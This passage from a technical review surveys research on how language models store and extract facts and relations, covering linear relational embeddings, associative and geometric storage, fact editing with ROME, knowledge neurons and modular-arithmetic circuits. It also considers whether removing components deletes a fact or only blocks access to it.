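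Tensor networks with fewer than a million parameters reproduced the facts better than separately trained low-rank matrices did, and better than the original Jacobian method, which averaged 0.41. The comparison with the Jacobian method is a little unfair, because Christ and colleagues trained their decoders on the correct answers, while the Jacobian method had eight examples per relation. They also scored the decoders against the true answer instead of the model's own. On subjects held out from training, in a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed decoders averaged 0.42, against 0.30 for always guessing the relation's most common answer. The networks do compress the relations, but they preserve them fairly roughly.

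To find out why compression worked, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation, a test they call cross-evaluation. The decoders for the gender that the model associates with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. A decoder specific to occupations should have failed on degrees. The occupation decoder even did better on characteristics than the decoder made for them. Among relations whose answers are countries, a decoder for one kind of subject, such as landmarks, also worked on others. Two fruit decoders, for inside and outside colour, scored only about 0.3 but were interchangeable.

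Some overlaps had more mundane causes. The decoder for a word's first letter also did well on superlatives, because "tallest" tends to begin with the same token as "tall". Some expected groupings did not appear. Relations to do with age, for example, had nothing in common. But similar blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract coarse properties such as "country of X" rather than individual relations.

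This could mean that the model has one mechanism for extracting the countries of landmarks, foods and cities, in which case removing it would damage all of those relations together. Or the vectors for landmarks and foods may encode their countries in similar directions, so that any decoder trained to output country names can read them, while the model uses different heads for different questions. Cross-evaluation can't distinguish these possibilities because it swaps the experimenters' decoders without changing the model.

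Christ and colleagues also tested whether their tensor network could produce a decoder for a relation missing from its training set. For ordinary relations, this worked only when the training set contained a near-duplicate. For 50 arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", decoders for the held-out relations averaged 0.96. The gap is unsurprising, since a model can calculate a sum without having stored the answer, which it can't do for a country's currency.

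### A readout that never sees the relation

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, investigated whether an LRE's success comes from the subject. They built an "entity lens" for OLMo 3 7B. Like an LRE, it uses averaged Jacobians, but these come from one neutral prompt, "France is known for", regardless of the relation under study. To read out France, they apply the Jacobians to the difference between France's vector and those of other countries, then rank every token in the vocabulary by the result. The lens is built without mentioning capitals or currencies or using examples of either.

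They then looked up the rank of the model's answer to each relation's question. A country's capital typically ranked about seventh, and its currency about 31,000th. The LRE's faithfulness was 0.88 for capitals and 0.40 for currencies. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens's score and the LRE's faithfulness was 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out all the relations about any one type of subject, such as people.

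When a relation has few possible answers, an LRE can succeed even if the subject's vector barely indicates the right one. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people, and faithfulness depends only on the first token. When asked for a person's father or mother, nearly every subject has a different answer, and the LREs failed whatever the lens showed.

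The result is less clear in six other models, where the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, a cruder readout, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the subject's vector, predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation also varied from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. But the cruder readout doesn't involve the relation either, so these results also suggest that much of what makes a relation look linear is already in the subject's vector before the model processes the relation.

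If so, a faithful LRE is weaker evidence about operators than it seemed. France's vector would already contain "Paris" and "French" in an easily extracted form, and the operator would only have to select one of them.

### Swapping the parts of an operator

Rohweder and colleagues tested which part of the LRE determines the relation. They split the formula into its constant term $b$, which is the same for every subject, and its subject term $\beta W s$, then combined one relation's constant with another relation's subject term. The test needed pairs of relations with the same subjects but different answers, so they chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model could name both. For Australia, the constant from "capital" plus the subject term from "largest city" should give Canberra if the constant determines the relation, and Sydney if the matrix $W$ does.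 They ran the same test on 24 athletes, using each one's sport and position.

| Correct answers for the constant term's relation | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Subject term from the neutral prompt | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
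| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The swap made little difference except for largest cities, where it eliminated four of the 12 correct answers. When Rohweder and colleagues re-estimated the constants 500 times from other countries and athletes, the swapped version stayed on average within about two answers of the original for all four relations. The constant alone yielded no capitals or largest cities, so the answers did depend on the subject term. The relation therefore seems to be encoded mostly in the constant, and the matrix, which looked like the operator, is largely interchangeable between the two relations.

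The matrix is not completely generic, though. A subject term estimated from a prompt about currencies recovered only six capitals and five largest cities. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may be interchangeable partly because the answers to both are cities. The father and mother relations share 748 subjects and have exactly the same kind of answer, so they would have made a stronger test, but their LREs almost never gave the right name.

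For grammar, the matrix seems to matter more. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) dropped the constant and used $Ws$ alone. In GPT-J, faithfulness fell only from 95 to 90 percent on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, but from 61 to 40 percent on factual and other semantic relations. So even within the LRE formula, the operator is not confined to one term.

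An operator can also work for some subjects of a relation and not others. The model answered every question about the 22 countries correctly, but the unmodified LRE for capitals reproduced only 12 of the 22 capitals. It reproduced seven of the nine from the standard dataset, but only five of the 13 for countries that Rohweder and colleagues had added, which appear less often in text. For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, the LREs tended to return the country's own name. The model evidently computes some capitals in a way that this operator does not describe.

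### Relations that run both ways

An LRE maps in one direction, from subject to object. Many relations also have a reverse, which language models handle badly. A model trained on "A is the parent of B" often can't produce "B is the child of A", a failure called the reversal curse. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) found that some small transformers avoid this failure, and that they represent relations in a different form.

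Kim and colleagues invented 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half the families, the training text left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was. A model could still work these out, since if B is A's husband and C is B's son, then B is C's father. They trained 27 models, varying the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All the models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay all did badly on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some models got nearly all the missing parents right and others still failed.

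Kim and colleagues then tested how each kind of model represented relations. In a bilinear representation, a relation is a matrix $M_r$ that scores pairs of people:

$$\text{score}(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

The score $s^{\top} M\, o$ should be near 1 if $o$ is the husband of $s$, and near 0 otherwise. Transposing the matrix reverses the relation, because $s^{\top} M\, o = o^{\top} M^{\top} s$, so the transposed "husband" matrix should work for "wife". Multiplying matrices should chain relations, so the "mother" matrix times the "husband" matrix should give "father".

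In a model without the curse, bilinear matrices from the middle layers identified the right person more than 95 percent of the time for families not used to fit them. The flipped and multiplied matrices also worked well in those layers. None of this held in a model with the curse. In both models, LREs were right around a third of the time or less, which is what someone would score by knowing the family and the relation but ignoring the subject. A search that used only LREs would therefore have found no operators in the model without the curse, even though relations behaved most like operators there.

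Kim and colleagues also tested what happened after an edit. They fine-tuned a single layer to change who one woman's husband was, then asked about the new husband's wife and the children's father. The better a model's bilinear fit, the more of these related facts changed to match ($R^2 = 0.94$). This is good evidence that the shared structure affects the model's answers, but weaker evidence about where it is, because the bilinear fit was strongest in layers 6 to 9, while edits spread best from layers 1 to 4. Kim and colleagues suspect that particular attention heads implement the relations but have not tested this. Nobody knows whether large models trained on ordinary text contain anything similar.

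### From a fitted operator to a removable part

Does a good fit give any reason to expect a part that an engineer could remove? The difficulty is that $W$ summarises many layers at once. Suppose only two layers lie between the subject's vector and the output, each with one attention head ($H$) and one MLP ($M$) side by side, as in GPT-J. If each behaves like a matrix for small changes, the whole stretch acts as

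$$(I + H_2 + M_2)(I + H_1 + M_1)$$

This multiplies out to nine terms, one for each route through the two layers. Four of them include no head, so they can't carry anything from "Davis" to the end of the prompt. The Jacobian is the sum of the other five: $H_1$, $H_2$, $H_2H_1$, $H_2M_1$ and $M_2H_1$. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, so 20 layers have about $10^{25}$ routes. $W$ is the total over all of them, so you can't tell from $W$ whether one head supplied nearly everything or thousands of routes supplied a little each. Two networks could differ in this way and still have exactly the same $W$ and $b$. Removing the one head might cleanly delete "plays the instrument" from the first network, but the second would have nothing comparable to remove.

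Existing evidence suggests that there are several routes. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise earlier work in which recall draws on attention heads and on MLPs at several token positions. In their own experiments, they kept each head's contribution separate and trained a linear probe to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed. It was right about 90 percent of the time in four models, relying on a few heads for some relations and on many for others. An LRE discards this per-head information. The probe doesn't establish which heads the model uses for each relation either, since it may rely on heads that the model does not use in the same way.

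*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar but more general result. Under certain conditions, if one model represents a relation linearly, so does every model that assigns the same probabilities to next tokens. If a network with a separate head for each relation represents a relation linearly, then a thoroughly tangled network with identical outputs would too. The theorem is about final-layer vectors, and Hernandez and colleagues read the subject at a middle layer, so it doesn't cover their LREs exactly. But it shows that this kind of linearity can depend on a model's outputs rather than on how the model is built.

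The causality test doesn't fill the gap, because it changes the subject vector $s$ and not the relation. It replaces Miles Davis's vector with something closer to Cat Stevens's but leaves "plays the instrument" as it was. The test does show that the model uses the directions in $s$ that the LRE identifies, which a passive probe can't show. But none of these experiments deletes an operator and checks whether the model can still compute other relations.

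An engineer could try to use the LRE for "capital of" to delete that relation in two obvious ways. One is to remove the constant term $b$, but $b$ is an average over the model's final outputs, not the contribution of any particular component. The other is to erase from every country's vector the directions that $W$ reads. This would probably damage answers about largest cities too, because the largest-city matrix worked so well in place of the capital matrix, but the recombination test alone can't confirm this prediction.

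The operator's output can also differ from the model's. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model's top answer was true only 2 percent of the time. The LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject in the same run, gave the true answer 54 percent of the time. On these prompts, the operator describes a lookup that the model could have completed but did not.

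LREs are evidence against one version of the list. An operator fitted on eight musicians works for hundreds of others, so the model can't be using a separate mechanism for each musician to get from the subject's vector to the answer. The list could still be in the early layers. When Hernandez and colleagues applied LREs to a subject's raw embedding, before those layers had processed it, faithfulness was much lower. The early layers have to add "trumpet" to the vector for Miles Davis and "guitar" to the vector for Cat Stevens, and they may well do so one fact at a time.

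## Where facts are stored and what removal would delete

A transformer could store "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" in its weights as one entry in a long list. Or it could encode "trumpet" in the vector for Miles Davis and use a general mechanism to extract it when a prompt asks for an instrument. Theorists have worked out both designs in detail for one-layer transformers. The two designs can give identical answers, but removing a fact, a subject or a relation would require changing different parts of the network in each.

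### A sum with one term per fact

Give each question a key vector $k$ of length 1 and each answer a vector $u$. The outer product $u k^\top$ is a matrix that turns $k$ into $u$ and turns any vector at right angles to $k$ into zero. An associative memory is the sum of one such matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_f u_f k_f^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by the key for fact $g$ gives

$$W k_g = u_g + \sum_{f \neq g} (k_f \cdot k_g)\, u_f$$

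The first term is the right answer and the rest is noise. The noise is small because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that such a matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of entries, which is far more than its number of dimensions.

Suppose a town has 1,000 people and ten relations, such as "mentor of" and "neighbour of", and each relation pairs every person with a different person. That makes 10,000 facts. If every fact has its own random key and $W$ is a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the right answer to a question scores about 1 and the noise on each wrong answer is typically around 0.14, so the right answer nearly always scores highest.

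A transformer has to build the key from the words in the prompt. In the main construction of Nichani and colleagues, attention does this by adding the person's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. The keys for "Ann's mentor" and "Ann's neighbour" half match because both include Ann's vector, but the MLP's nonlinearity can in effect raise each match to a high power, so half matches have little effect. In this design, "mentor of" has no component of its own, and its vector is just one part of 1,000 keys. Facts don't have their own neurons either, because each neuron writes a vector that is a weighted sum over all the facts.

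Nichani and colleagues also give a version without an MLP, which stores one entry per subject and one per relation. The entry for France adds up all its answers (Paris, French, euro), and the entry for "capital of" adds up all the capitals (Paris, Tokyo, Rome). Only Paris is in both, so it scores highest when the two entries are added. This version is much closer to a factored description, since removing the "capital of" entry leaves Paris, French and euro tied. But it works only if different relations have different answers. In the town, where anybody could be anybody's mentor or neighbour, the relation's entry would not help narrow down the answer.

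When Nichani and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on random facts, the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its total parameter count. Within limits, MLP and attention parameters could replace each other. So even in a tiny model, the facts do not determine where the network stores them.

### Answers inside the subject's vector

The embeddings in these constructions are random. If training can shape them, they can do the storing. Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved this for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where each relation matches the subjects one-to-one with a shared set of $N$ answers. A one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly with embeddings of length

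$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and a three-layer MLP whose width grows in proportion to $R \log N$. For the town, $d$ is about 600. A town of a million people would need only about 1,200.

The construction gives each person a code of 60 entries, each +1 or −1, with any two codes different enough to tell apart. Ann's embedding is a stack of ten blocks: her mentor's code, her neighbour's code and so on. One extra entry at the end is zero. The embedding of relation number $j$ is zero everywhere except in that last entry, which is $j$. Attention adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives all ten of Ann's answers plus the number of the relation in question. It then computes

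$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{10} \Big( [\,v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+ - [\,-v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+ \Big)$$

where $v_\ell$ is block $\ell$, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise, entry by entry. Suppose the question is about relation 3. In the term for $\ell = 3$, the subtracted amount is zero, so an entry of +1 comes out as 1 − 0 = +1, and an entry of −1 comes out as 0 − 1 = −1. The block passes through unchanged. In every other term, the subtracted amount is at least 2, which pushes both brackets to zero. Only the code of the right answer survives.

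This MLP is a selector with one term per relation, and it contains no information about who mentors whom. Those facts are now stored in the embedding table, where they take up no less space than before. For the town, the table has about 600,000 numbers.

### Deleting facts and blocking access to them

An engineer who knew all the vectors could remove things from the town as follows.

| What to remove | Facts lost | Associative memory | Geometric storage |
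|---|---|---|---|
| Who Ann's mentor is | 1 | Subtract one term | Blank one block of Ann's embedding |
| Everything about Ann | 10 | Subtract ten terms | Blank Ann's whole embedding |
| "Mentor of" | 1,000 | Subtract 1,000 terms | Blank the mentor block in all 1,000 embeddings |

(Removing Ann removes only the answers to questions about her. She can still be the answer to a question about somebody else.)

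With geometric storage, one could also remove "mentor of" much more quickly by deleting the mentor term from the MLP. The model would then fail every question about mentors but answer questions about neighbours as before. Deleting the neighbour term would do the reverse, so the two terms would pass the test of double dissociation. But deleting the mentor term would only block access to the facts, because all 1,000 mentors would still be in the embeddings. Anyone with the weights could read them from the mentor block, or put back the missing term, which has the same form for every relation and requires no knowledge of the town.

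The associative memory has a similar weak point. If attention no longer picks up the words "mentor of", the MLP receives only Ann's vector and can't select among her ten answers, even though it still stores every term. Asking the model questions would not reveal whether an engineer had deleted the facts or only blocked them. The difference matters a lot for hazardous knowledge, because restoring a selector could bring back a thousand facts at once.

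Geometric storage doesn't guarantee that each relation has a removable selector, either. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a network that selects with one attention head per relation, so each relation would have its own removable part. They also describe a deeper network with only two heads per layer, none of which belongs to a single relation. With 16 relations, each relation gets a four-digit binary number. An opening layer copies the subject's blocks to the relation's position, then each of four further layers checks one digit and erases the blocks whose digit is wrong, until one block is left. Removing one of these checking heads would make eight relations return a blend of two answers and leave the other eight unchanged.

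### A frozen MLP with new facts

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training produces such a selector by training one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between two and 16 relations. In the largest case, 128 dimensions were enough for trained embeddings, while embeddings frozen at random values needed 512. A linear map for each relation could read the right answers from the trained embeddings almost perfectly, as expected from the geometric design.

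The experimenters next froze the trained model and generated an entirely new set of random facts. For each subject, they used the linear maps to calculate the shortest embedding that would encode its new answers, then replaced the old embedding with it. The frozen MLP achieved substantial accuracy on the new facts without retraining, whereas an MLP that had stored the old facts would have scored at chance. When they repeated the swap on models trained with frozen random embeddings, accuracy was near chance, so the weights in those models did hold the facts.

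This is good evidence that the first group of MLPs selects answers rather than storing them. It doesn't show that such an MLP divides into one selector per relation, because the experimenters edited the embeddings and left the MLP whole. They also edited the embeddings one relation at a time. The model usually gave the new answer for the edited relation and kept its answers for the others, so the answers inside an embedding were fairly separable.

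That separability depends on the embeddings having enough dimensions. With 16 relations stored in 48 dimensions, the model answered 59 percent of questions correctly, and 84 percent of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. If the errors were random, that share would be 0.4 percent. Erasing one relation from embeddings this crowded would presumably damage others.

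### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Researchers can't look up the keys or the blocks in a large language model, so they began by searching the activations. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which uses three runs of the model. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore the activation at one layer and one token to its value from the normal run, then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

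Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the input lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, to its noise-free value recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers then restored early-layer vectors while holding the later MLPs at their noisy outputs, and most of the recovery disappeared. Holding attention at its noisy outputs did not have this effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

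Mor Geva and colleagues developed this into a staged account in 2023. As summarised in *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), early and middle MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token, and the model then extracts the one that the relation calls for. In a prompt that begins "Miles Davis plays the", the relation comes after "Davis" and can't affect the vector there, so any attributes that the model adds to that vector must serve many possible questions.

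### Edits that work in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of one MLP as an associative memory and adds one outer product to it:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several preceding texts. The vector $\Lambda$ is set so that the edited matrix returns a new value for that key, one that leads the model to say "Paris". The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on them. On a standard test set, ROME produced the new answer 99.8 percent of the time, but this doesn't by itself show that the edited layer had been storing the old fact.

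In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested edits to 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that the edits did not work best in the layer where causal tracing finds the fact. They should have if an edit works by replacing a stored fact. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

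ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation within layers to explain. But they found the same lack of connection with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried different goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results.

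A simple explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can make one layer push strongly towards "Paris" while another still contributes "Seattle". Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, also question whether a successful edit shows where a model stored a fact. An edit meant to remove a fact can therefore stop the model from giving it as an answer while the fact is still stored elsewhere in the network.

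### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim about location in 2022. They argued that a fact depends on two to five "knowledge neurons", which they found by estimating how much each neuron's activation contributes to the right answer. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of that answer and had little effect on other answers.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". By the same measures, grammar was about as localised as facts. But zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but isn't a plural word. Editing the neurons shifted the probabilities but overturned at most 5.2 percent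 of the model's choices between singular and plural. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 2 and 48 percent, depending on the model and the test set. These neurons contribute to an answer but seldom determine it, which is what we would expect if each fact is spread over many neurons.

Niu and colleagues also found that ROME edits don't spread to equivalent statements. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Whether or not those patterns count as knowledge, the failures fit an associative memory fairly well. Such a memory maps keys to values but not values to keys, and "tooth pain" may be a different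 key from "toothache".

### Two routes to the same fact

Patching an activation overwrites everything earlier layers have put into it, which makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieves a fact or merely passes it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoided this problem by swapping weights instead. They fine-tuned four language models on 1,000 invented facts about which actors had starred together, then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen tokens. Any information about the invented films in the grafted model must come from the grafted weights.

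Using the fine-tuned weights at two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. Sometimes one place was enough. An earlier version of the paper, *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five tokens. By that measure, using the fine-tuned weights only at the last token gave 53 percent accuracy in Google's Gemma, and using them only at the actor's name gave 28 percent in GPT-2 XL.

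Nief and colleagues then looked for the components that matter at the last token, using the reversal curse to separate the skill from the facts. One model had seen each pair of co-stars in only one order, so it had learned the task but could not answer in the other direction. Another had seen both orders. Copying the attention output matrices and the late MLPs from the second model to the first at the last token restored most of the missing performance in Gemma and Llama 3, without changing the other attention weights. Fine-tuning had therefore put specific facts in the late layers as well as at the subject.

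The models learned these facts in fine-tuning, mostly from templates, and facts from pretraining may be stored differently. Gemma showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, though each route was weaker by itself. Where both routes exist, removing one will not reliably remove the fact.

### Edits that spread along a row or a column

ROME's key depends on the subject and not on the relation, so editing one fact can change others. When Liu and colleagues used ROME to change the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British in a model, the model's answers about his wife and other unrelated matters also changed. They wondered whether editing at the words that express the relation would work better.

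First they repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation instead of the subject. Nearly all the recovery came from the last token of the relation. The vector at that token accumulated typical answers to the relation up to the middle-to-late layers, such as names of countries for "is a citizen of". The MLPs contributed more to this than attention did. This resembles the associative memory without an MLP, in which the relation raises the scores of all its possible answers.

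Liu and colleagues then edited a later MLP, using a key from that token. Each figure in the table is the percentage of tests in which the correct answer to an unedited question stayed more likely than the inserted answer.

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Same subject, other relations | Same relation, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 78.6 |
| ROME, at the subject | 41.1 | 76.0 |
| At the relation | 86.9 | 35.1 |
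| At the relation, with a constraint to protect other subjects | 78.5 | 68.6 |

An edit at the subject also changes other facts about the same country, and an edit at the relation also changes the same relation for other countries, so neither changes only one fact. The constraint helps because it requires the edit to preserve the outputs for a sample of other subjects, but the constrained edit carried over less well to rephrased prompts than ROME did (71.5 percent against 96.4 percent). The same trade-off appeared in GPT-J.

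### Storage at each stage of recall

The evidence favours an associative memory at the enrichment stage, with the subject as its key. "Miles Davis" is more than one token, so no single row of the embedding table can hold his instrument, and the early layers have to supply it. The tracing experiments suggest that MLPs do this in GPT-2 XL, although attention seems to do it in models based on Qwen. Ravfogel and colleagues probed five language models for facts about people and scored each answer as 1 divided by its rank. The average score rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, which fits the weak results of LREs on raw embeddings. If one key retrieves many attributes together, that would also explain why ROME's edits spread to a subject's other relations.

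Once the subject's vector contains those attributes, extraction looks more like geometric storage. The 28 percent result in GPT-2 XL is a natural version of the freeze-and-swap test. The weights at the end of the prompt had never been trained on the invented films, yet they sometimes extracted the right co-star from the enriched vector for an actor's name. The experiment is not an exact match for the test because the graft also replaced the attention weights that determine what information moves on from the actor's name. For facts from pretraining, the evidence that later layers only select attributes already in the vector is still mostly correlational.

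In Gemma and Llama 3, the late layers add another associative memory at the last token, where the key can combine subject and relation. To delete "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" from such a model, an engineer might have to remove entries from both the early and late layers. Disabling whatever extracts instruments could stop the model from naming the trumpet, but "trumpet" would still be in the vector for Miles Davis, where a probe could read it.

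## Operations and numbers in arithmetic

Arithmetic should suit the factored description better than geography or music, because a model can calculate a sum without having stored the answer. Researchers have analyzed arithmetic in more detail than any kind of fact, and for one small model they have worked out the equations it uses.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. Totals wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The model was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and then answered nearly all the others correctly, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

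The embedding matrix places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$, and its coordinates are $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the attention heads and the MLP do by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

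The output weights combine these two values into a score for each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other, but one circle would leave very little margin. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score 1.4.

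This network divides into parts, but they correspond to frequencies rather than to operators or operands. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency, and the 44 neurons for frequency 14 affect the output almost entirely through that frequency's sine and cosine. Removing a frequency weakens the network's answer to every sum, without deleting addition or any particular number. For example, removing frequency 35 would lower the right answer's score from 5 to 4 and raise the score of the answer that is 8 too high from 1.4 to 2.4. The change would be the same for 2 + 3 as for 60 + 70, because the score depends only on $a+b-c$.

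Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the model's output scores one at a time. The loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose significantly when they removed any of the five, but did not rise when they removed any other frequency. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they erased the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. These losses are averages over many pairs, so the claim that every sum is affected equally depends on the formula.

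One operand is easy to remove by blanking its embedding. Doing this to 36 would spoil the 225 sums that include it, although the model could still give 36 as the answer to 10 + 26. But this only stops the number from entering the network, so we learn little about how the network adds. A model that only adds also cannot show whether a second operation would have had its own components.

### Two algorithms for the same sums

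The multiplication in those identities relies on attention, because a head multiplies what it reads by a weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention weights to add modulo 59. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The one with ordinary attention used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

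The second can only add the two embeddings together, so its MLP starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. Pairs with the same total all have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network finds the total by working out which line the midpoint is nearest. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza, after the slices around those lines. It has a blind spot. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre, although their totals are 8 and 10. In the formula for one circle, the blind spot appears as an extra factor:

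$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the second network's scores when the experimenters isolated single circles, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

When all but three circles were removed, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network scored 91.4 percent. With one circle left, the Pizza network scored 32.8 percent, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs that differed by certain amounts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the two numbers. So removing a circle from the Pizza network should reduce its accuracy most when the two numbers are equal and hardly at all when they lie on opposite sides of that circle. People describing what the network knows would be unlikely to group sums by the difference between their operands.

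*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by several others. That may well be right, but an engineer removing parts from a particular network has to work with the version it contains. The number of parts also varies between networks trained on the same task, since the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight frequencies.

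### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text and must distinguish several operations. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation sign to the end of the prompt, where MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of these layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

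Most of these neurons follow crude rules. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are the same. Each rule favours many answers besides 158, but together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For each operation, they matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

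Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems to which that rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because each problem falls under several rules. Zeroing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the rules relevant to a given problem, brought accuracy close to zero in Pythia-6.9B. In a grid with operations as rows and pairs of numbers as columns, deleting a rule damages scattered cells, such as the subtractions with results from 150 to 180, rather than removing a whole row or column.

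The four basic operations do have partly separate neurons. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone, and Nikankin and colleagues treated the four as separate circuits at this level. But the rest mattered for at least one other operation, and this figure comes from comparing rankings of neurons. Zeroing the neurons unique to addition might still harm subtraction, or it might leave much of addition working. (Removing arithmetic as a whole, by ablating neurons or editing weights, is a coarser test than removing addition while sparing subtraction.)

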